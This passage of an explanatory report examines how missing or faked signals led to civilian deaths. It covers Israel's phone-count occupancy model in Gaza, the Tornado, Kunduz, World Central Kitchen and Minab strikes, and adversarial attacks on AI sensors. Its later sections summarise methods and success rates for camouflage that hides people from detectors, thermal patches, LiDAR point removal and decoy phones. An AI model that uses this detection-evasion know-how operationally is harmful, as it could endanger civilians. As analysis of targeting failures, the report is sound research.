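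The researchers attribute the fall in Gaza to the power cut. Some of it must have other causes, since bombs destroyed routers, and families who fled left nobody to keep theirs running. The figures are still relevant to the military's model, which used Wi-Fi as well as phones. They also show a problem with any fixed baseline, since nearly a quarter of the Tel Aviv routers dropped out within a month without a comparable power cut or evacuation.

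The military was well placed to notice the failures. Israel controls Gaza's telecom networks, as Kingsley reports, and local providers publicly announced major outages, so an analyst using Bayes' rule could have known when the channel was blocked. Washington Post reporters saw the Beersheba control room on a Monday in December 2023, and a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza that evening. If the military's formula had been applied to new data that night, it would have shown almost the whole territory emptying at once.

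That would have been impossible, because very few people could leave Gaza. Anyone who left one sector had to be in another, so the estimates for all 620 sectors should have added up to roughly the whole population. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2026), in *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics*, used this fact to correct for lost signals. They estimated daily how many adults were in each of Gaza's five governorates from the number of active Facebook users. Their formula, leaving out a breakdown by sex, is:

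people in an area = Facebook users in the area ÷ θ

Here θ is the share of adults in Gaza who are active on Facebook. Darin and colleagues recalculated it every day by subtracting deaths and departures from the prewar adult population, then dividing the total number of users by the result. When power cuts take users offline across Gaza, θ falls along with the user count, so the estimates do not change.

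The same correction would work for phones. For example, a closed territory might start with 1,000 people and 500 phones in the north and the same numbers in the south. Later, only 100 phones are working in the north and 300 in the south. Comparing these counts with prewar levels gives 20 per cent of the original population in the north and 60 per cent in the south, or 200 and 600 people, which accounts for only 800 of the 2,000. Dividing the 400 working phones by 2,000 people gives 0.2 phones per person, so the corrected estimates are 500 people in the north and 1,500 in the south.

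The correction fails when the damage is uneven. If a further outage halves the number of phones detected in the north to 50 while nobody moves, the estimate for the north falls from 500 to about 290. Darin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that Facebook users are equally common in every governorate. Their method does not measure movement within a governorate, so an officer could not have used it to find out who was in a house.

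Their results suggest that the military's estimate for the north as a whole was roughly accurate. They estimate that between 14 October and 20 November 2023 the adult population fell by 73 per cent in the Gaza governorate and 61 per cent in North Gaza, leaving about 29 per cent of adults in the two combined. In February 2024 the Southern Command official put the number still in the north at around 300,000, or about 27 per cent of the 1.1 million who had lived there. The comparison is loose, because the dates differ and the official may have had other sources. But it suggests that the weakest part of the method was going from estimates for a sector to estimates for a single house, at least outside a general blackout.

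### The Malaka family's house

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military told The New York Times that it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and dozens of relatives had since joined them. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were on the bottom two floors and that at least 42 died. They drew a family tree for the reporters and supplied photographs of many of those inside.

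The surrounding neighbourhood, Zeitoun, had largely emptied. If its population had fallen by 73 per cent, as Darin and colleagues estimate for the whole governorate, the formula would have reduced the 16 prewar residents to four. Kingsley likewise concludes that the estimate would have been only a handful of people. Phone reception failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so tracing the residents' own phones might have found nobody.

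The military has not disclosed what estimate its officers had, or whether they used the model for this strike, so the case shows only what the method would have produced. Restoring the phone network would not have been enough to correct the estimate. Even with perfect reception, the formula would have started from 16 residents and reduced that number, when the true number had more than tripled.

Eight officers told Kingsley that an estimate could also be hours old by the time the bomb fell. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to the armed group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

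### Warnings, and the counts nobody made

From November 2023, senior officers of the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was leading to catastrophically imprecise assessments. Two senior US military officials described these conversations to Kingsley. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians. According to internal military assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks.

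Counting the dead after strikes would have shown how far off the estimates were. Eleven officers who helped choose targets said the military rarely tried to count them, even when it reviewed a strike. The outages made it harder for anyone else to count. The first reports of the Malaka strike emerged only when the network came back three days later. One of the brothers said most of the dead never entered the official records because their bodies remained under the rubble.

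The evidence that the method existed is strong. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most spoke anonymously, but sources who talked to other news organisations described much the same calculation, and the military has shown reporters the map. There is much weaker evidence on how wrong the estimates were, consisting of expert warnings, a few reconstructed strikes and the model's obvious flaws, so nobody can give an average error or say how many people died because of the errors.

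The permissive rules were a separate cause of deaths. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) cites intelligence sources who said the mass killing of civilians resulted from the army's lenient policies, not from a mistake. A more accurate count would have prevented a strike only if commanders had been unwilling to kill that many people.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

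The military did not answer The New York Times's questions about the model. It acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October, and said that its methods "adhere to the rules of law". It argued that the scale of the Hamas attack, militants hiding among civilians and the tunnels beneath Gaza all affected what precautions were feasible. The military told The Washington Post, in a general defence of its data tools, that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage".

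Just Security considers the practice unlawful but describes how the military could defend the model itself. Early in the war, there may have been no practical way to get better intelligence on every target, and a statistical estimate may have been better than no data. Statistical estimates can also be more accurate than conventional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed it was 245.

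Even a crude count was an improvement on the first week of the war. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that officers didn't really count the people in each house that week, because they couldn't tell who was at home. The tank estimate is still a poor precedent. Factories numbered tanks in sequence, so a small sample could indicate the total, and bombing a factory did not remove the numbers from captured tanks. The Allies could also check their estimate after the war, whereas the Israeli military seldom collected the figures needed to check its own.

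Officers had other ways to check for civilians. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. In earlier campaigns, they had commonly watched the building itself at length. Just Security argues that Israel could have put almost any building in Gaza under surveillance within minutes, because the territory is small and many drones were overhead.

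The pace of bombing made such checks difficult. By 2 November 2023 the military said it had hit 12,000 targets with the help of its AI targeting system, or about 450 a day. Spending an hour tracing phones for each target would have required nearly 60 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The Washington Post reports that the military's target centre had about 300 soldiers, many of them vetting targets. Checking every target would have been demanding but possible, and fewer checks would have been needed because not every target was a home. Phone tracing would still have failed during an outage, when only a camera or a person on the ground could have helped.

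A rough estimate is useful if officers treat it as rough. But a low estimate can do more harm than no estimate if it allows a strike to go ahead without a closer look, because with no estimate the number of civilians would at least remain an open question.

### A simple model among AI tools

The occupancy model used basic arithmetic, and the reports do not describe it as machine learning. It was used alongside two AI systems, Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel, which proposed buildings and other sites to attack. The AI Incident Database lists an "unnamed collateral damage estimation model" beside them, so readers could easily mistake all three for the same kind of technology.

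AI may still have influenced how officers used the model. A former chief of staff said analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. Faster target-finding left less time to check each house, which made a quick formula more attractive.

Some estimates may have drawn on more than phone data. Two people told The Washington Post that software used image recognition to analyse drone footage and combined the results with phone counts. The footage would have provided a sign of civilian presence that did not depend on the phone network. But the air force analysts' calls for more drone surveillance suggest that this was not routine, at least in late 2023.

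### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the army was still using the method in May 2025, and was recording homes as empty or nearly empty while bombing families inside them. Green now meant that 0 to 20 per cent of residents remained. One source said that the whole area around him in Khan Younis was green when it clearly had not emptied. The lower threshold could mean that the military had tightened its definition or that different units used different tables. The basic calculation had not changed. If 80 per cent of an area's residents had supposedly left, the army counted a house with ten prewar residents as having two.

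In the same period, a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that the area had been evacuated. It is not known whether anyone ran the occupancy model for that house. +972 Magazine also learned of a strike on a school that killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there, but it did not learn how the army made that estimate. The army had not replied when the article appeared.

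Israeli planning that summer still included monitoring evacuations. In Israel Hayom's *Inside the IDF's plan to relocate 1 million Gazans* (2025), Erez Weiner, who had led operational planning at Southern Command during the war, said the work included "verifying that there is a response on the other side" and checking that people were really moving, but he did not say how this was done.

There is no public evidence that Israel has used the model outside Gaza. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* examines attacks in Lebanon in March and April 2026, and notes that Israel has never publicly explained how it estimates collateral damage. In one attack, a missile killed a man while his wife and children survived elsewhere in the flat. Wes Bryant, a former US targeting expert, judged that Israel had probably located him through his phone and human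 informants. If so, Israel used phone signals to find one known person, which is a different task from counting everyone else in the building.

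## Which other strikes went wrong over a missing or unseen signal?

In Gaza, Israeli officers assumed that homes were empty when phones were silent. Four other attacks between 2003 and 2026 went wrong over different cues: a transponder's reply, an entry on a list of protected sites, a logo on a car roof, and a note that a naval building had become a school.

### The Tornado that did not reply

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries from their own side. The Patriot battery received no answer. British investigators suspected that the transponder had lost power, although it had appeared to the crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal,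 2004).

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry's findings, explains that the Patriot system recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado, which gave no IFF response, matched them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat.

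A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence can be poor evidence that it is hostile when nearly everything in the air is friendly. For example, 10,000 radar contacts might consist of 10 enemy missiles, which never reply, and 9,990 friendly aircraft. If 1 per cent of the friendly transponders have failed, about 100 friendly aircraft are also silent, so a silent contact has only a 9 per cent chance of being hostile.

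The flight path then has to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft, which it does badly if the criteria are loose. If every missile matches the criteria but so does one friendly aircraft in ten, a silent contact that matches has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. If only one friendly aircraft in a hundred matches, the chance is 91 per cent. These illustrative figures show why the board's complaint about the criteria mattered as much as the broken transponder.

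FlightGlobal says that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications suite. This means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that the computer fired by itself. Patriot has both automatic and semi-automatic modes, according to a paper on its history by the American think tank CNAS (2017). But US Central Command investigated and concluded that the crew fired, and that they followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The Register (2004) quotes a British finding that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

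Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. With two such incidents, that implies only about eleven engagements, so the percentage is a rough guide to the system's reliability.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, then reviewed Patriot. According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed an already well-known weakness in identification.

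The Army later developed a new Patriot interrogator that uses Mode 5, an encrypted IFF standard with more modern signal processing. The interrogator was still in developmental testing in 2012, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Better equipment makes it less likely that a friendly aircraft's reply will go missing, but designers still have to decide how much weight the computer should give to a missing reply.

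### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. At least 42 people died. The law professor Crootof recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the United States called the strike a "tragic incident".

The hospital's entry on the US military's no-strike list should have protected it. MSF had supplied the coordinates, and headquarters had them. But US Central Command's inquiry, published in April 2016, found that the gunship had taken off early to help troops under fire, without a full briefing or the list loaded. A fault during the flight then stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, which removed another chance to give the crew the missing information.

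Afghan forces wanted the gunship to hit an intelligence compound that the Taliban had seized. The crew had left their planned orbit to avoid a missile threat, and from there the coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received by radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

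Shortly before firing, the gunship's crew read the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

The Kunduz strike involved no AI. A computer eventually gave the correct position, but the crew disregarded it, whereas the crew in Kuwait accepted a computer's wrong classification. A general instruction to trust the machine, or to trust the crew, would have prevented at most one of these attacks.

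The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF disputed this and called for an independent inquiry. Commanders ordered that aircraft carry key data from take-off, so crews would still have it if communications failed. This addresses the lost link but not the error at headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list and still missed the hospital.

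### The aid convoy in Gaza

An Israeli drone killed seven workers for the charity World Central Kitchen on the night of 1 April 2024, striking their three cars one after another. The charity had agreed the convoy's movements with the army, and its logo was on the roofs of the cars. The logos were visible in daylight, and Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* calls the convoy "visibly marked", but the Israeli military's inquiry, published four days after the strike, found that the drone's camera could not make them out in the dark.

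The agreement should also have identified the people in the cars as aid workers, even at night, but its details had not reached the people controlling the drone. They thought they had seen a gunman with the aid trucks that the cars were escorting, and they assumed that gunmen had then moved into the cars. Military officials told reporters that an operator had probably mistaken a bag for a weapon.

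That last part resembles the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which the military mistook water containers for explosives and killed ten civilians. A missing cue alone would not have caused either strike, but it left the operators with no evidence against what they believed they had seen.

The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded several senior commanders. An Australian was among the dead, and the Australian government appointed its former defence chief, Mark Binskin, to review the Israeli inquiry. He concluded in August 2024 that the army had not knowingly attacked the charity but had made serious errors and broken its own procedures.

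Neither inquiry blamed an AI system, and there is no public evidence that one proposed the convoy as a target. Software might not have done any better. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and aid convoys can look military because they use armoured vehicles, travel in groups and communicate a lot by radio. A charity's logo also differs from the red cross or red crescent, so a program trained only on the legal emblems would miss it even in daylight. The proposed markings that work at night would help with the first of the two missing cues, but a drone team would still need to know which convoys the army had approved.

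### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, three missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab within a short time. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while a letter from 25 Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children.

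The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base's perimeter until a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Washington Post (2026) found that imagery showed separate entrances by early 2016. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as military, The New York Times (2026) reported.

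In Minab, evidence that the building was a school existed, but not in the database that planners used. In 2019 an American analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the note in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating the database entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

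The databases did contain a general warning. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Such an alert is close to what the Gaza phone model lacked, since it marks an answer as unreliable. But if the alerts appeared on a large share of the targets, they would have done little to show commanders which entries were wrong, and commanders could have heeded them only by checking or dropping many targets at once.

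Target vetting is an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

#### What AI had to do with it

US forces used AI heavily in the opening strikes. The Maven Smart System combined data feeds and proposed ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not public whether the school was one of them.

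In March, most informed sources thought AI had little to do with the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. Former military officials agreed in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing outdated data that people had compiled and entered into Maven. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer whom Livingstone interviewed also agreed, but he had no inside knowledge.

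However, on 15 October Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that investigators had found three causes: faulty intelligence, outdated satellite photographs and excessive reliance on AI. *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays the findings but does not explain what the reliance on AI involved.

The two accounts can both be true. A planner working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label, so the error could have existed without AI. AI could still have contributed if people treated Maven's output as already checked, or if they had too many targets to look at each one in the time available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, holds people responsible and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The evidence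 for stale data is strong, since the satellite images are public and several news organisations have reported the failures in detail. The evidence that AI contributed rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report.

More automation could also have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Even a simple check might have been enough for a school with a public website, but it would not have helped the World Central Kitchen convoy, which was not on any map.

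#### An investigation without a published report

The officer in charge submitted a report in April 2026, but Central Command kept it for further review. CNN's sources said commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts examine all the relevant material. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. President Trump has said a mistake or old intelligence was a "possible" explanation, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

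On 20 October Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the inquiry was continuing. Bloomberg's sources said the report was nearly finished and the military meant to publish it after the midterm elections in November. It had not appeared by early December. Kaine, one of the senators, had asked in July why the school remained on the target list for years after the analyst raised a concern (Kaine, 2026). That question has no public answer.

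The Pentagon has cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job was to prevent such errors. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the few people left there could not investigate the Minab strike.

### What each system took silence to mean

| Case | Cue that should have helped | Why it was absent or unseen | Conclusion drawn | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
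| Tornado, 2003 | IFF reply | Suspected power failure | Hostile missile | Computer misclassified the aircraft, crew fired |
| Kunduz, 2015 | No-strike list entry | List not loaded, data link failed, headquarters missed the match | Taliban-held compound | Targeting system found the right building, crew chose another |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Roof logos and agreed route | Darkness, details not passed on | Gunmen in the cars | No known role for AI |
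| Minab, 2026 | Evidence of a school | Note in an unlinked tool, old records, bypassed alerts | Part of a naval base | AI used in the campaign, its part in this strike disputed |

The Patriot's software treated the lack of a transponder reply as evidence that the Tornado was an enemy. In the other three cases, the missing signal did not make anyone look hostile. The attackers already had some reason to strike, and no sign of protection reached them that might have stopped them. The first error puts anyone with a broken transponder at risk. The second endangers people only when something else has marked them as a target, but it can affect far more people, because most civilians carry no transponder or emblem and are not on any list.

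Treating a missing signal as "unknown" would avoid both errors, but the danger of waiting for more evidence depends on the time available. A Patriot crew facing a real anti-radiation missile may die if they wait. The planners of the Minab strike had weeks, and their target was a building that could not move. Even in Kunduz, where troops on the ground had asked for help, the crew had time to describe the building to headquarters before they fired. The argument for acting on a missing signal is therefore strongest in air defence and very weak for fixed targets chosen in advance.

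### Has an enemy ever fooled an AI system about civilians?

None of these four attacks is a proven case of an enemy deceiving an AI system about the presence of civilians. The known causes are a suspected power failure; missing data and a broken link; darkness and poor communication; and old records. There also appears to be no confirmed case elsewhere on the public record by late 2026. Just Security mentions the risk that an enemy might misuse protective emblems or corrupt a model's training data, but does not present either as having happened in a known strike.

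The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because cases are hard to confirm. Investigators would have to recover what the sensors received, establish that an adversary had altered it, show that this changed the software's output, and then publish the findings. The Pentagon withheld its investigation report on the Kabul strike as classified, and Just Security is still urging Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms played a part when civilians die. Without the sensor records, outsiders would struggle to tell a successful deception from a failed transponder or an ordinary mistake.

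## How can an adversary remove or fake the signals?

Nobody has publicly documented an enemy deceiving an AI system about civilians, but in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik lists six reasons armed forces have to try. Some require an adversary to fake a cue, and others to remove one.

In Kwik's main example, which is fictional, an occupying army guards a town with sentry guns that use AI to recognise enemy soldiers. The army's opponent gives away turtle figurines at the market, each with a pattern that makes the guns' software classify it as a rifle. The guns kill dozens of villagers who are carrying the turtles home, and public outrage forces the army to withdraw the guns. The opponent needs a 3D printer and a skilled team, but no AI weapons of its own.

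The table gives an example of each motive, based on Kwik's examples. The last column shows what the adversary has to do to the cues and is not part of his list.

| Motive | Example | Remove or fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide forces | Patches on uniforms stop an autonomous tank from detecting soldiers | Remove |
| Borrow protected status | Special sunglasses make the tank classify soldiers as Red Cross staff | Fake |
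| Cause friendly fire | Corrupted software makes a tank classify its own side as the enemy | Fake |
| Draw fire onto civilians | Turtles make villagers look armed | Fake a weapon, or remove signs of civilians |
| Simulate human shields | Dozens of non-existent civilians appear around a military site | Fake |
| Destroy trust in a system | The sentry guns seem to malfunction, so their owner withdraws them | Either |

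Hiding the signs of civilians draws fire onto them only if the other side already has a reason to strike, as it did in Kunduz and Minab. The turtles work without such a reason because they make the villagers themselves look like targets. Kwik says the motive for this tactic is that civilian deaths damage an army's legitimacy, especially when the army's own weapons cause them.

An adversary can also add false signals by simulating human shields, which makes a lawful strike look too harmful to carry out. This puts no real civilians at risk at first, but an army that has called off strikes because of fake crowds may start to doubt reports of real ones.

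In 2020, Jacob Simpson argued on The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, that the central goal of any campaign against an enemy's AI should be to make the enemy lose trust in it. He suggested that a single successful deception might permanently destroy that trust, but gave no case in which this had happened. The effect on civilians would depend on whether commanders then checked buildings more carefully or ignored the system's warnings along with its mistakes.

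### Silencing phones

Switching a phone off removes its signal and requires no special equipment. A commander can order troops to switch off their phones, and an armed group can confiscate the phones of everyone in a building. Governments can order a network shutdown, which affects a whole region, while a jammer covers a smaller area.

These methods do not all remove the same cues, although software that only counts phones would record the same drop in every case. If a government blocks only mobile internet, apps can no longer report their users' locations, but phones still exchange signals with the masts. If the masts shut down too, phones transmit very little to them, though some may still send Wi-Fi signals. A jammer produces radio noise that a suitable receiver could measure.

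Civilians also take their own phones off the network when they fear being tracked. In a televised speech in February 2024, Hassan Nasrallah, then leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, told supporters to break their phones, bury them or lock them in an iron box. He was trying to stop Israel from tracking his fighters. But a family that followed his advice and stayed at home would have disappeared from any phone count of the kind used in Gaza.

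A family may switch off its phones out of fear, or a militia may collect them to make the house look empty. The sensor data can be identical in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as witnesses or intercepted orders, to tell which happened.

The fear of tracking is reasonable. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes repeated attempts to locate US personnel's phones through Middle Eastern mobile networks, before and during the war with Iran. Some could be linked to an Iranian phone operator. US Central Command told Congress in April that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. Sherman's *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (2026) calls this the first known activity of its kind against US forces.

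It is less clear whether tracking led to any attacks. The network data show requests that phone companies blocked, and experts told the Financial Times that linking a particular strike to phone tracking would need further investigation. A US official denied that tracking had played a significant role. Even so, the threat of tracking gives soldiers and civilians who live or work near them a reason to turn off devices that could show they are there.

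Sound is another signal that an adversary can suppress. Ukraine built an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, and Russia responded by muffling the drones. Ukraine then adjusted its detection algorithms. Kwik uses this exchange to show how quickly each side adapts, but he gives no figures for how well the muffling worked. Because the case concerns drones, it is evidence that armies remove cues in war, but not that they have done so to hide civilians.

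### Hiding people from cameras

Cameras can detect people who aren't carrying phones, but researchers have found ways to make software miss a person in plain view. A person detector gives each possible detection a confidence score and discards those that score too low. Certain printed patterns lower the score. Using one is an adversarial attack, which means giving a model an input designed to cause an error.

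Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, designed camouflage clothing of this type in *AdvTiles*. In computer-generated scenes, the clothing hid its wearer from a range of detectors 86.2 per cent of the time on average. The real clothes they made succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from most viewing angles.

Distance weakened the effect considerably. The table uses results from the computer-generated scenes to compare the clothing with a random camouflage pattern not designed to fool software.

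| Distance from camera | Wearer missed, designed pattern | Wearer missed, random camouflage | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

Without any deception, the detector missed nearly a third of people in random camouflage at 9 metres, so a missed person is weak evidence of an attack. Most military drones observe targets from much farther away than the distances tested, though a small attack drone or a ground robot may come this close.

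Older patterns can stop working. A patch from 2019 hid people from the detector YOLOv5 in 12.6 per cent of images, no better than the 12.8 per cent for random camouflage. Much of this failure came from the patch's small size. When Wang and colleagues repeated the pattern across the whole outfit, the figure rose to 62.1 per cent.

An attacker does not always need to know which detector the other side uses. Clothing designed against one model, YOLOv8, also hid people from three others in 97, 76 and 63 per cent of cases. Because the rate varies so much between models, a soldier who wore the clothing without testing it against the enemy's system would be taking a considerable risk.

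Printed colour patterns generally don't affect thermal cameras, which can detect people in the dark. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a patch that changes how warm a person appears. In physical tests, a fixed version succeeded 76.55 per cent of the time on average across different views and ranges. A version that adapted to its surroundings succeeded up to 91.55 per cent of the time in urban and wilderness settings.

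An adversary would probably use such clothing to hide soldiers, not to get civilians bombed. But the results show that a camera cannot fully make up for missing phone signals, because its detector can miss a person standing in the middle of the picture.

### Removing objects from LiDAR data

The most thorough tests of signal removal involve self-driving cars. Many of these cars use LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional map of points. A pedestrian appears as a cluster of points, and the software cannot recognise the pedestrian's shape if those points are missing.

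Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used laser light to make a sensor discard genuine reflections. With the sensor on a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. In another test, a person walked in front of a stationary vehicle and disappeared completely from the data. The attack worked outdoors from up to 10 metres away, on one older model of sensor.

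The attack also defeated software that combined LiDAR with a camera. Cao and colleagues applied the effect to recordings of 100 pedestrians and ran them through three such programs. The programs detected between 63 and 80 per cent of the pedestrians without the attack, but each detected 4 per cent with it, although the camera images had not changed. One of the programs confirmed an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlapped by at least half, so removing the LiDAR points made it discard the camera's detection.

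Three years later, the range and speed had increased more than tenfold. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. At least 96 per cent of their removal attacks succeeded, up to the point where the car would have had to brake. In another test, a car running real self-driving software failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into it. Their scenario assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height, so a military vehicle on broken ground would be harder to hit.

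An attack's success depends heavily on how much of the signal it removes. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on nine LiDAR-based detectors using recordings of real traffic. The detectors missed a vehicle in 94 to 100 per cent of cases when the attack removed every point in the vehicle's direction, but in 50 to 77 per cent when it removed 90 per cent of those points. The few remaining points were often enough for the better detectors to find the vehicle.

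These percentages cover only the moments when the simulated attack took effect, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. The targets were all vehicles, and none of the LiDAR experiments involved a military system. The experiments show that an outsider can delete an object from a sensor's data without breaking into the computer that processes it, but not how often this would work on a battlefield.

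### Making people and vehicles appear

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to design decoy phones. According to Military Times, AI-generated "personas" would produce phone signals that mimic real people's behaviour. Each device would have at least two personas at first and four or more later. Some versions would be small enough for one person to carry. The project is at an early stage, and a prototype is not due until its second phase.

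The Pentagon's call for proposals is aimed at hiding American troops, not inventing civilians. Switching off the troops' phones would not be enough because, as the call notes, an adversary can also learn from "periods of inactivity". If all the phones around a headquarters go quiet on the same evening, an adversary may infer that a mission is about to start. Decoy signals could fill the silence. In 1941, Japan used decoy radio signals to mislead American analysts, who believed the Japanese fleet was still at home while it sailed towards Pearl Harbor.

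Widespread decoys would still make phones a less reliable sign of civilian presence. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of the town's buildings were occupied, a detected signal meant a 97 per cent chance that somebody was inside. If decoys raised the share of empty buildings with a signal from 5 to 50 per cent, that chance would fall to 74 per cent. An army that knew about the decoys would have reason to give less weight to every phone signal, including those from real phones.

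Decoys might also shift the danger from one group of people to another. The Financial Times reports that during the war, Iran and allied militias hit several hotels in the region, in some cases injuring US personnel or contractors. A decoy that imitated a group of soldiers could draw a missile and endanger anyone living nearby.

An adversary can also fake the position of a ship or aircraft. Both broadcast their positions by radio, and the open civilian systems have no built-in way to confirm that a broadcast is genuine. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The tracks looked plausible on a map, but webcams that the faker had not controlled showed both ships in port at Odesa.

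Physical decoys have a similar weakness. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, but it has no warm engine for a thermal camera to detect. Lights on a timer can make an empty house look occupied, although nobody goes in or out. These decoys are among the cheapest available, and they fool both people and software.

Generative AI can produce realistic satellite images of buildings or crowds that don't exist. These images don't change what the satellite records, so an adversary has to get them into the data that analysts use, perhaps by posting them online or breaking into a network. Palantir's idea of adding recent social media photos to civilian harm estimates would give an adversary an easy way to supply false evidence.

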